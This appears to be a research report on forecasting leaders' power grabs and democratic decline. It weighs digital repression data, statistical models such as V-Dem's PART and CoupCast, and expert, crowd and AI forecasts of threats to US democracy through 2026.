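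*Disinformation and Regime Survival* (2024) is the most relevant study for democracies. It was the first global comparison of how government disinformation relates to the survival of democracies and autocracies, and it combines the DSP's disinformation scores for 148 countries with V-Dem's data on episodes of regime transformation. But it covers only one of the five forms of digital repression, and a link with survival would not show whether disinformation increases before a decline begins.

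A direct test would compare the digital repression scores of every democracy that began to decline, over the three years before onset, with those of similar democracies that did not decline in the same years. If censorship and arrests increased just as often in the second group, these increases would be poor warning signs, even if they were common in the first.

### The Kofi Annan Foundation's forecasts

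The Kofi Annan Foundation commissioned a system that uses digital data to forecast electoral violence, including government harassment of the opposition, which makes it relevant to power grabs by leaders. The foundation's *Predicting Electoral Violence* (2023) describes how the forecasting team took two V-Dem ratings for each election, one for government intimidation and one for violence by others. The team reduced each rating to three levels (none, limited or severe) and used the worse of the two.

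The team built 37 small models from V-Dem, DSP and World Bank data. One used only the level of violence at the last election, and another used 32 DSP scores. The team trained the models on national elections since 1989 with two machine-learning methods, then averaged nine of the better ones to produce forecasts for 2022 and 2023. In the main out-of-sample test, the team predicted outcomes for each year from 2011 to 2021 after training only on earlier years. The table gives one-year-ahead results for one of the two methods, a random forest.

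| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC-PR | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the last election | 86% | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Violence at the last election | 83% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Full set of V-Dem indices | 83% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Full set of DSP scores | 82% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| World Bank data on population, health and income | 75% | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Average of nine models | 84% | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
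| The same average without the full DSP model | 85% | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The AUC scores are averages over the three levels, so guessing would give about 0.33 on AUC-PR and 0.50 on AUC-ROC. The DSP scores predict electoral violence well by that standard, and almost as well as V-Dem's own indices. But the two sources seem to contain much the same information, because the combined forecast was slightly more accurate without the full DSP model. The team kept that model anyway to cover a wider range of possible causes.

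That comparison leaves in some digital data, because another of the nine models also includes some DSP scores. A cleaner comparison is between two versions of a model based on V-Dem and World Bank data, one with a group of digital infrastructure variables and one without. In the main test, both versions had the same results on all four performance measures. In a harder test, which used training data up to 2015 to predict elections from 2016 to 2021, the digital variables raised AUC-PR from 0.73 to 0.76. This small gain may not come from the DSP scores, because the group also contains internet use and several V-Dem ratings of the media and elections.

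The target is also easier to predict than a takeover. Equatorial Guinea had the highest risk score for 2022, although observers reported no visible violence there, because repression was so severe that no functioning opposition took part. A model can get such countries right every time by identifying them as stable dictatorships. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether digital scores can warn of a change in a country that is still democratic.

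### Why the data can mislead a model

The DSP scores cover only 26 years, and social media barely existed at the start of that period. Lindberg counts 105 autocratization episodes in the past 25 years, enough to test a few digital indicators. But Rau and Stokes list only 23 periods of erosion by elected leaders, fewer than the number of questions in the DSP survey. Digital repression has also increased in both democracies and dictatorships, so it would help to compare each country with the world average for the same year.

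Another problem with the DSP scores, as with V-Dem's own indicators, is that the same experts may rate both the predictor and the outcome. The Digital Society Project calls its questionnaire "our survey of V-Dem experts". In the Kofi Annan Foundation's system, V-Dem's experts also rated the electoral violence that the model was meant to predict.

Freedom House data has the same problem as V-Dem data. Sagir and Varlioglu (2020), in *Explaining the Relationship between Internet and Democracy in Partly Free Countries*, used a random forest to predict democracy scores for 2013 to 2017, and online censorship was the most important input. But Freedom House produced both the censorship and democracy scores, and both reflect limits on free expression, so the result may largely show that Freedom House's ratings are consistent with each other.

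Hindsight can make this worse. The Digital Society Project (DSP; 2019) released its first dataset in April 2019, with scores going back to 2000. Experts who scored Turkey for 2012 already knew how Erdoğan had governed since. The early years of the Kofi Annan Foundation's test have the same weakness, since no forecaster in 2011 could have used DSP scores.

Digital repression can also be the result of a power grab, because governments often use it in response to a crisis. Rosson and Anthonio link 64 of the 2025 shutdowns to protests. If a president postpones an election and the government cuts off the internet when crowds gather, the power grab caused the shutdown. In other cases, a shutdown mainly confirms control that the leader already has. Uganda's government cut internet access during the election of early 2026, in which the president won a seventh term.

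Annual scores can hide the order of events. Digital repression in Tunisia fell sharply after protesters overthrew the dictator, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in January 2011, so the data for that year make low repression look like a cause of the regime's collapse. Frantz and colleagues avoid this problem by using the previous year's repression score. The same lag is less reliable for autocratization, because V-Dem sometimes moves the start of a decline to an earlier year.

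Digital repression, like a populist's election victory, can be a useful warning of a takeover even if it doesn't cause one. For example, a leader may censor critics in preparation for a takeover.

### A test of whether digital data add accuracy

As with event counts, the modeller would compare two models of onset that differ only in the digital data. The baseline would contain the usual V-Dem scores and their recent changes, including media censorship and freedom of expression, along with income and the leader's time in office. The second model would add the previous year's digital scores, with use and capacity as separate inputs. If the baseline left out media censorship, the digital scores could improve the forecast merely by acting as a proxy for it.

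Both models would forecast the same later years, and the modeller would compare their AUC-PR and Brier scores. To check whether a gain could be due to chance, the modeller could shuffle the digital scores among countries within each year and repeat the test many times. If the shuffled scores often improve the forecast as much as the real ones, the gain is not evidence that the digital data help.

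The fairest test would use only data released before each forecast, but the DSP's releases go back only to 2019. If the modeller also leaves out 2023 to 2025, when the onset labels are still incomplete, four test years remain. At 4.2 onsets a year, that is about 17 cases. Catching one more would raise recall by about 6 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large improvement.

A second test could use the term-limit records of Versteeg and colleagues as the outcome, so that the same experts don't supply both the predictor and the outcome. It would measure whether digital scores from two years before the end of a president's last term help to predict who tries to stay in office, in a model that also includes the V-Dem scores from the same year. Experts assigned those digital scores after most of the attempts had happened, so hindsight could still affect the result, and the modeller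 would need to confirm it with presidents whose terms have not yet ended.

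## Statistical forecasting models and their track records

Several research teams have combined predictors like these into models that estimate the risk in every country. The models forecast outcomes ranging from political instability of any kind to coups that overthrow a leader, and only one treats self-coups as a separate category. None of the teams appears to be publishing current forecasts, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tests on past data.

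### The Political Instability Task Force

The best-known older model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA funded. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, tried to predict, two years ahead, which stable countries would suffer a civil war, a mass killing of civilians or an "adverse regime change". They found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003 and had usable data for 117. They matched each of the 117 with three countries in the same region that stayed stable around the same time, then compared all four as they had been two years before the onset. Their final model has only four inputs:

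- the type of regime, in five categories
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether four or more neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

Income, inequality, inflation, oil exports and ethnic diversity were not significant once these four variables were in the model. Regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with "factionalism", in which hostile blocs compete for power and refuse to compromise. Its odds of an adverse regime change were 157 times those of a full autocracy. Because there were only 49 such onsets, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21 to 1,164.

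The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the Polity project's coders had considered low-level violence when identifying factionalism, so the input might already contain part of the outcome. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest, and the results for regime type barely changed. That is a good answer for civil wars but a less convincing one for regime changes, because Polity's coders supplied both the regime type and most of the scores that defined those changes.

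The well-known figure of over 80% accuracy comes from the matched samples, in which a quarter of the cases became unstable. Goldstone and colleagues also ranked all eligible countries for each year from 1995 to 2004, using a model estimated only on earlier data, and counted a place in the top fifth as a warning.

| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by risk | 18 | 233 |
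| All others | 3 | 992 |

The model caught 86% of the onsets, but 93% of its warnings were false alarms. It would have issued about 25 warnings a year for fewer than two real onsets. The ranking was still informative, since instability followed 7.2% of the flagged country-years, compared with 0.3% of the rest.

Extending the lead time from two years to four lowered accuracy in the matched samples only to 75%. The drop was small because infant mortality and regime type change slowly. The model can therefore identify fragile countries years ahead, but it is little help in predicting when a crisis will come.

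The test was also not fully blind, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four inputs after studying data up to 2003. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model on other periods. Its predictive power varied substantially. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, do not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The peak would also be expected if the inputs happened to suit the years Goldstone's team had already studied.

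Nobody can run the original model today, because its data on discrimination have not been updated since 2009. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler model based on regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last crisis. Its one-year version scored 0.108 on AUC-PR, which is about five times the 2.0% base rate but means that precision averaged only about 11%.

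They also tried to model each kind of instability separately, which would have been more useful for predicting power grabs, but the results were poor. Fewer than half of their 109 onsets involved an adverse regime change. Goldstone and colleagues had reported 88% accuracy for adverse regime changes alone, but that figure came from matched samples, not the later test.

### What "adverse regime change" caught and missed

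An adverse regime change usually meant a fall of at least six points on the 21-point Polity scale within three years. The category also included radical revolutions, the collapse of central government and contested breakups of countries.

This rule worked well for sudden self-coups in otherwise peaceful countries. The Task Force's list includes Lesotho in January 1970, when Prime Minister Leabua Jonathan annulled an election he was losing, and South Korea in October 1972, when President Park Chung-hee declared martial law and dissolved the National Assembly. It also includes Swaziland in April 1973, when King Sobhuza II repealed the constitution, and Belarus in 1995–96, under Lukashenko. But the same label also covers ordinary coups and France in June 1958, when parliament gave Charles de Gaulle emergency powers. The perpetrators aren't listed, so a modeller would have to pick out the self-coups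 by hand.

The rule missed three groups of power grabs:

- **Countries already in crisis.** The Task Force merged overlapping events and made no forecasts for countries with an episode under way. Its entry for the Philippines starts in 1969 and its entry for Peru in 1982, so Ferdinand Marcos's martial law of 1972 and Fujimori's self-coup of 1992 do not appear separately.
- **Slow takeovers.** A leader who costs a country one point a year never reaches six points in three years.
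- **Existing autocracies.** A country at −5 or below cannot fall six points, because the scale ends at −10.

Goldstone and colleagues cite Venezuela in the early 2000s as an example of factionalism, the most dangerous condition in their model. But Venezuela has no entry on their list, so a warning about Hugo Chávez in those years would have counted as a false alarm and lowered the model's measured accuracy.

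### V-Dem's forecasts of a fall in regime class

V-Dem's main forecasting model, Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART), is closer to what a forecaster of power grabs needs. *Democracy Facing Global Challenges* (Lührmann, Gastaldi et al., 2019) introduced it as the first model for forecasting autocratization. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) describes it in more detail and gives Hungary and Poland as examples of the decline it should anticipate.

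V-Forecast uses the PART model to estimate the risk that each of 169 countries will drop at least one Regimes of the World (RoW) class within two years, whoever causes the drop. Besides gradual erosion, Lührmann and colleagues cite a military coup (Thailand in 2014) and a government's violent response to protests (Bangladesh in 2012) as examples of causes.

V-Dem trains PART's three component models on over 7,000 country-years. The first is a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero. The second is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The third is a gradient-boosted forest, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Averaging the three models' estimates is more accurate and less erratic than relying on one model. But it is hard to tell which variables produced a high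 estimate, so a user who sees a risk of 30% does not know whether to watch the army or the president.

PART achieved an AUC-PR of 0.45 in tests for 2010 to 2019, far better than the 0.115 for Baillie and colleagues' two-year model, but V-Dem's task is probably easier. Most of PART's inputs come from the same project as its target, and a country just above a class boundary is easy to identify as at risk.

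Lührmann and colleagues count nine democracies that broke down in the ten years to 2018. Only Mali's collapsed suddenly, after a coup, and they attribute the other eight breakdowns, including those in Turkey, Nicaragua and Venezuela, to gradual erosion. A model that detected only the conditions for coups would have missed most of them, which makes the test period promising for assessing forecasts of executive aggrandizement. But PART's headline scores also cover falls in autocracies and falls from liberal to electoral democracy, so they do not show how well it predicted these eight.

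A student project, *Data for Democracy* (Warode, Winkler and Wirth, 2022), suggests that the choice of method matters too. It used V-Dem data up to 2015 to predict the same kind of fall in 2016 to 2020. Two methods performed about equally well in earlier checks, but one was clearly better in the final test, which supports V-Dem's decision to average several models. The weaker method's three most important inputs all concerned elections, such as the independence of the election authority. A model like this might be slow to react to a leader who starts by weakening the courts.

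### How V-Dem's published forecasts turned out

V-Dem published its first list of high-risk countries in May 2019, covering 2019 and 2020. According to Swissinfo, the five most at risk were the Philippines, Fiji, Mali, Hungary and Guatemala.

V-Dem's clearest correct forecast was for Hungary. A year later, its *Democracy Report 2020* announced that the country was no longer a democracy. Hungary was the first EU member state that V-Dem had classified as an autocracy, as the advocacy group Democracy Without Borders noted. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had caused the decline, so V-Dem had correctly warned of a takeover by a sitting leader.

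However, the Hungary forecast counts as a hit only with older versions of the V-Dem data. V-Dem now dates the country's fall to a lower class to 2018, the year before the 2019–2020 forecast period began, so anyone who scored the forecast with current data would record a false alarm. Hungary was also a fairly easy choice, because its scores had been falling since 2010. At a base rate of 4%, five countries picked at random would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one hit.

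The other four forecasts are harder to judge. Soldiers overthrew Mali's president in August 2020, for example, but a coup counts only if the country's RoW class also falls. V-Dem does not appear to have published a comparison of its live forecasts with the outcomes, so there is no reliable list of misses. At the base rate, about seven of the 169 countries would have fallen a class in those two years, and a full assessment would need to include any of these that V-Dem had ranked as safe.

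PART's public page has a chart for each country showing the estimated risk in every year since 2011, with colours that mark whether a fall followed. V-Dem produced the estimates for past years by rerunning the model on version 12 of its data, so they are tests on past data and not the forecasts that V-Dem published at the time.

The page still shows forecasts for 2022 and 2023, almost three years after that period ended. Their scores would again depend on how events are dated. Soldiers seized power in Gabon in August 2023, but Democracy Without Borders lists Gabon among the countries that became closed autocracies in V-Dem's 2025 report, which covers 2024. If the change is dated to 2024, a high risk estimate for Gabon would count as a false alarm even though the coup took place within the forecast period.

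The most prominent recent case is the United States, which fell from liberal to electoral democracy in the 2025 data, as Democracy Without Borders reports. PART was built to predict this kind of event, but its public forecasts had stopped two years earlier, so there is no published forecast to score.

### The Democratic Space Barometer

V-Dem's companion tool forecasts large changes in six areas of democracy, whether or not the country changes class. *2022-2023 Forecasts*, by Beger, Maxwell and Morgan, estimates the probability of a large fall within one year (a "closing event") and of a large rise (an "opening event") in each area.

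| Area | What the V-Dem index measures |
|---|---|
| Associational | Freedom and independence of civil society |
| Economic | Corruption among public officials |
| Electoral | Citizens' power to hold the government accountable through elections and parties |
| Governing | Checks by the legislature and courts |
| Individual | Equality before the law and personal freedoms |
| Informational | Media freedom and free expression |

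The division is useful because gains in electoral democracy often hide declines in other areas, as noted in *The Closing Space Barometer*, CEPPS's guide for people who run democracy programs. The "governing" area is closer to executive aggrandizement than any other published target. It would probably have captured the fall in legislative constraints on the US president in 2025, even if the country had stayed in the same class.

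The model consists of 12 random forests, one for openings and one for closings in each area. Each area has its own threshold for what counts as an event. A country can have a high probability of both an opening and a closing, since one may follow the other within the two years. Beger and colleagues suggest that such a result may mean the country could change in either direction.

The "governing" area has two faults as a forecast of power grabs. Its target still includes coups, because soldiers who close a parliament also trigger a closing event. And a leader can weaken the courts a little at a time without ever triggering a closing event, because the fall has to reach the threshold within a single year.

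The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the toolkit for aid workers to use when planning programs. The dashboard's forecasts, like PART's, stop at 2023, and the US government closed USAID in 2025.

### A model with a separate class for self-coups

The model with the most suitable target also has the least public evidence. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes monthly forecasts for every country over the following three years. They cover regime breakdown in general and four specific kinds: coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalization guided by the sitting government. The training data are the Historical Regimes Data, which record how each regime since 1789 ended.

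The four are worth modeling separately. A V-Dem policy brief summarizes research by Djuve and Carl Henrik Knutsen on how mass protests can lead those in power to change the system themselves, through a self-coup or by negotiating a transition with the opposition. A model that pools all breakdowns would treat protests as a sign of risk without showing which of the two outcomes was more likely.

The usual predictors also work differently for different kinds of breakdown. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2020), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, found that low income was related to breakdowns through popular uprisings. An intermediate level of democracy clearly predicted coups and transitions guided by the government. The forecasting model uses this study's short list of predictors as a baseline for testing whether sets of variables on particular themes do better.

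Djuve's summary calls the models "high-performing" but gives no scores. No full paper or set of country forecasts appears to be public, so readers cannot check this claim. The outcome they predict also excludes failed self-coups, like Yoon's in South Korea, and gradual slides into autocracy under elected leaders.

The chance of a self-coup in any one month is also extremely small. At Goldsmith's rate of 1.5% a year, it is about 1 in 800 for the average country. Monthly forecasts for 170 countries over three years would total about 6,100, but only seven or eight self-coups would occur in that time, and some of those would not end a regime. Even an excellent model would give almost every country a probability close to zero almost every month.

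### Coup forecasts

Forecasts of ordinary coups have a longer public history. Jay Ulfelder, the Task Force's former research director, published annual forecasts from 2012 to 2015, and Andreas Beger continued the work with estimates for 161 countries in 2017.

CoupCast estimated the probability, for each month, that a coup would overthrow each of the world's national leaders, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Predicting Regime Change*. Self-coups could not count because the leader stays in office. For example, CoupCast was still producing estimates when Tunisia's president seized extra power in July 2021, but the event counted as neither a correct forecast nor a missed one.

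Coup forecasts can still help forecast takeovers. A leader overthrown by soldiers this year cannot close parliament next year, so a four-year estimate of takeover risk should allow for the chance that the leader loses office first. The risk of a coup may also rise after a leader tries to stay past the end of their term, as happened to Mamadou Tandja in Niger.

CoupCast's estimates end in August 2021. Curtis Bell, who started the project at the One Earth Future foundation, later moved on to maritime security. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, and Jonathan Powell, who co-created the Powell and Thyne coup list, now directs it from the University of Kentucky. CoupCast's page still lists a relaunch planned for spring 2025, but there is no sign that the estimates have resumed.

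### No public forecast of onset

No public model appears to both forecast the onset of autocratization episodes, as defined in V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) data, and test its forecasts on later years. Boese and colleagues modelled onset, but to explain past declines. PART predicts changes in regime class instead.

The gap is surprising because the episode dates, the code that produces them and hundreds of possible inputs are all free to download. One likely reason for it is that it can take years to find out whether a forecast of onset was right.

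### Rare events, changing causes and abandoned projects

The models differ in what they count, but all of them have stopped producing public forecasts or never started.

| Model | Can a sitting leader's power grab count? | Latest public forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force | Yes, if the fall is steep and the country was stable | None that anyone can still update |
| PART | Yes, if the country drops a class | 2022–2023 |
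| Democratic Space Barometer | Yes, if an index falls sharply within a year | 2022–2023 |
| Djuve's model | Yes, if a self-coup ends the regime | None found |
| CoupCast | No | August 2021 |

Money only partly explains why these forecasts end. The same few people built many of the systems, so a forecast can also end because one researcher changes jobs. Beger, for example, worked on the 2017 coup forecasts, PART, the Democratic Space Barometer and Baillie and colleagues' model.

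Forecasting models are hard to correct for causes that change over time. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig found that the risk of regime breakdown has risen and fallen in cycles since 1789, and that income, economic growth and the level of democracy were more clearly related to it in some periods than in others. Using the full two centuries of data gives a modeller more cases, but many come from conditions that no longer exist. Baillie and colleagues trained their model only on the 25 years before each forecast. That keeps the data relevant but leaves fewer events to learn from, and the model may still be out of date if leaders adopt new methods.

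A forecast can also change the outcome. V-Dem presented its first list of high-risk countries as "an invitation for action". If foreign governments or local activists responded and prevented a decline, a good forecast would count as a false alarm. There have been too few live forecasts to tell whether this has ever mattered.

Scoring the existing forecasts would be an easy improvement. V-Dem has published a probability for each of the 169 countries for 2022 and 2023, and version 14 of its data, which runs to 2023, would be a sensible version to score them against. The result would still be uncertain, because at the base rate 2019–2020 and 2022–2023 together would contain only about 14 falls. If the model had ranked 10 of those countries as high-risk, its recall would be 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 88%. Narrowing that interval to ten points either side would take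 about 80 falls, or more than twenty years of forecasts, and even longer for self-coups alone.

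## Forecasts by experts, crowds and AI systems

The statistical models no longer produce public forecasts, but political scientists, forecasting enthusiasts and AI systems still do. Most of these forecasts concern the United States, and some can now be checked because their deadlines have passed.

### Experts' record before 2025

Since 2018, Bright Line Watch has asked political scientists for the probability of specific events, such as election disputes leading to violence that kills more than ten people. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* (Little and Bright Line Watch, 2024) checked the forecasts for 69 events that would clearly harm democracy. On average, 254 experts answered each question. They gave the events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. For the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%.

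The experts were much better at ranking the events than at estimating their probabilities.

| Median expert forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | About 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

A median forecast of 60% therefore meant that the event probably would not happen, while one above 75% was a serious warning.

The quarter of experts who gave US democracy the lowest ratings made the least accurate forecasts, which were only slightly better than answering 50% to every question. Specialists in American politics made the best forecasts, though even they overestimated the risks by almost 20 percentage points.

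These results partly support Little and Meng's concern about pessimistic experts. Experts whose forecasts were neither too high nor too low rated US democracy at 70 out of 100, compared with 65 for all experts. But the questions changed from survey to survey, so the results cannot show whether pessimism has grown. Bright Line Watch had also asked about only nine neutral events, too few to distinguish pessimism about democracy from a general tendency to overestimate how often things happen.

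Little and Bright Line Watch then developed a correction that lowers the forecasts to match how often such events had occurred. Individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20. Taking the median of all experts improved it to 0.17, and correcting the median improved it to 0.10. Someone who knew the base rate and always answered 22% would also have scored about 0.17, so only the corrected median was more accurate than that. However, they fitted the correction to the same events they used to measure its accuracy, so it needed a test on new events.

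### Forecasts for Trump's second term

The uncorrected forecasts were soon too high again. In Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025), experts gave a 51% chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country, before 2026. They gave a 40% chance that he would use his constitutional authority to adjourn Congress. Trump did neither, and forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, had put the chances at 20% and 8%.

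Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) collected forecasts for 2025–2026 from experts, Metaculus and Mantic (an AI forecasting startup). The table shows the median of the three, using the corrected expert forecasts. The outcomes come from Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026), which reports on the group's July 2026 survey.

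| Event | Combined forecast | Happened by August 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department overrides normal procedures to protect the president's allies | 66% | Yes |
| Justice Department overrides normal procedures to pursue an opponent | 62% | Yes |
| Government tries to revoke a naturalized American's citizenship for later conduct | 53% | Yes |
| President or another official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 53% | No |
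| US authorities imprison a citizen abroad | 23% | No |
| Trump invokes the Insurrection Act | 22% | No |
| Government suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 14% | No |
| Government denies the citizenship of a US-born child of non-citizens | 13% | No |

If none of the other five events happens by the end of 2026, the combined forecast will have a Brier score of 0.11. Giving all eight events a 37.5% chance, the share that would have happened, would score 0.23. The combined forecast's score would be good, but eight related questions about one government are a small test.

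The correction helped with the most alarming events, lowering the experts' forecast for the suspension of habeas corpus from 50% to 14% and for the invocation of the Insurrection Act from 65% to 30%. But it also left their forecast that the Justice Department would override procedures to pursue an opponent at 41%, compared with 67% on Metaculus. Bright Line Watch based the correction on earlier years, so the corrected forecasts may be too low if a president becomes more willing to break norms.

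Forecasters also underestimated how highly experts would rate US democracy. According to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), Metaculus forecasters had expected a rating of 50 at the end of 2025, and Mantic 52. The actual rating was 60 in late December, then fell to 56 after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. By July 2026 it was back at 60, the highest of Trump's second term. Metaculus forecasters expected it to fall to 51 by the end of 2026, while two AI systems expected 56.

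The midterms in November 2026 may have made such a fall less likely. The Democrats won (Van Green (2026), *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory*), showing that the opposition could still win a national election. Political scientists told NPR that democracy was one of the winners (Langfitt (2026), *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*). Nearly all voters who backed Democratic candidates and 81% of those who backed Republicans were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately (Van Green (2026), *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*). Bright Line Watch does not appear to have published new ratings since the election.

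### Two indices of the threat to US democracy

The Authoritarian Threat Index is based on a survey of democracy scholars that began in 2017. Protect Democracy's *About the Authoritarian Threat Index* explains that every weekday the researchers contact a random sample from a pool of about 1,000 scholars. The scholars rate six areas, including treatment of the media and limits on the executive, from 1 (normal for an established democracy) to 5 (severe enough to make the country undemocratic). The index is an average of these ratings of current conditions, not a forecast.

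Survey respondents also estimated the chance of democratic breakdown, and their average answer in November 2022 was 19.2%. At Treisman's estimated risk of 0.07% a year, the cumulative chance of breakdown would take about 300 years to reach that level. One country's outcome cannot settle this disagreement quickly, because a democracy with a 19% risk of breakdown will usually survive.

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch's experts gave an average probability of 8% that by 2032 Americans would be unable to vote out those in power, and another 27% to a system with unfair elections and weak checks. Their estimate of the risk of democratic breakdown is therefore 8% or 35%, depending on whether the second system counts as a democracy.

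Metaculus and Bright Line Watch launched an index with more precise questions on December 11, 2025. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) describes 39 yes-or-no questions, which forecasters answer separately for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. They can update their forecasts at any time and compete for $10,000 in prizes. Metaculus also worked out the answers for 2021 to 2024 to provide base rates. The value of the index is the average probability across all questions.

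By August 2026, 11 of the 37 questions still in use for 2025–2026 had resolved "yes", four of them before the launch. The other seven were the five that Metaculus forecasters had considered most likely and two that they had thought unlikely.

The index value can fall just because less of the forecast period remains. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year and six months pass without it happening, the chance for the remaining six months is only about 11%, even if the underlying risk is unchanged. After adjusting for this, Bright Line Watch found that most forecasts had been fairly stable since January. The main exception was the risk that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure, which had risen.

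One reader of the announcement objected that left-wing academics had chosen the questions and scored the Biden years too generously. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch had also criticized Biden, and that the project was designed to test the group's own experts. A biased choice of questions would distort the index value but matter less for comparing forecasters, since they all answer the same questions. Biased scoring of past years could do more harm, because forecasters use those scores to set base rates.

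### Turning a slow process into yes-or-no questions

Question writers make a gradual power grab forecastable by choosing an observable act, a threshold and a deadline. For example, they might replace "Will the government put pressure on universities?" with "Will the federal government open formal investigations of at least 5 top-50 universities?" Anyone can check the answer to the second question, but it is "no" whether the government investigates four of these universities or none.

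Every question can resolve "no" while checks on the leader weaken. Judges might avoid rulings they expect the president to ignore, in which case no official has to defy a court order. A legislature can stop investigating the government without passing a law or holding a vote. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the US president fell steeply in 2025, but no single event marks the fall.

An average can also understate the overall risk. Suppose a president could escape the courts' control in ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance of happening. The index would be 10%, but the chance of at least one happening would be 65%.

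A question can also resolve "yes" when little has changed. In January 2026 Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for the House of Representatives less than six months after leaving active duty. Her filing met the criteria for a Metaculus question about military leaders entering politics, which forecasters had given a 7% chance of resolving "yes". That resolution would raise the average forecast across 37 questions by about 2.5 percentage points, twice as much as if the estimated risk of habeas corpus being suspended rose from 5% to 50%.

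Most of the questions cover only whether someone attempts a harmful act, not whether the attempt succeeds. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked experts what would probably follow six kinds of attempt. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat, the experts gave a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. If the president announced a suspension of habeas corpus, they gave a 60% chance that it would take effect for at least a day. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds if one is made gives the risk of a successful attempt. Experts are probably too pessimistic about these outcomes as well, and Bright Line Watch has no past data to correct for this.

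Even carefully worded forecasting questions can fail. Metaculus annulled a question about company mergers because the question misdescribed the government's role and depended on non-public information. Metaculus also wrongly resolved a question about military deployments in US cities as "yes", then annulled and relaunched it.

Questions about a future democracy rating would capture gradual decline better than questions about specific events, but they would also reflect any bias among the experts who assign the rating. Asking both kinds would make it easier to notice when one is misleading.

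### How good AI forecasters are

On general questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so typical bots remain much weaker than the best ones.

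Other comparisons give similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

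Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that tournament questions are short-term, which limits what they can show. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has a stake in the debate, but the objection matters for power grabs because few leaders dismantle a democracy in the time these questions cover. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round, for example, all resolved between January and May.

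On the questions in the US Democracy Threat Index, AI systems and people mostly agree about the more distant future. For 2027–2028, the correlation between the Metaculus forecast and the median of three AI systems was 0.88, or 0.65 excluding questions that had already resolved "yes" in 2025–2026. For the open 2025–2026 questions, it was only 0.30, largely because the AI systems and people disagreed about whether past events had met the criteria.

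Preseen and FutureSearch, another AI forecaster, correctly identified Lacore's candidacy as qualifying. FutureSearch also found a government contract that settled a question about benefits for companies linked to political donations. But Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus forecasters gave 3%. Bright Line Watch did not find the evidence sufficient. AI systems may therefore be useful for finding relevant events, as long as people check the results.

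Relying on history can also mislead an AI forecaster when a leader breaks with precedent. In September 2025 Mantic, which often cited historical base rates, gave an 18% chance that the government would try to revoke a naturalized American's citizenship for conduct after naturalization. Metaculus forecasters gave 60%, and the government did try. However, Mantic's 7% forecast for the imprisonment of a US citizen abroad looks better so far than the experts' corrected forecast of 41%.

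### No test on power grabs in particular

No published test appears to measure how well AI systems predict power grabs by sitting leaders. The US Democracy Threat Index comes closest, but it covers one country, and many of its questions are about topics such as pardons or government contracts. Bright Line Watch has asked experts whether Trump will try to stay in power after his term ends in January 2029. That question would be a direct test, but it will provide only one outcome.

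Past cases are of little use for testing AI systems, because a model's training data may include the outcome. Recent news reports, for example, show that Bukele stayed in office, and leaving the date out of the question would not remove that information from a model trained on them.

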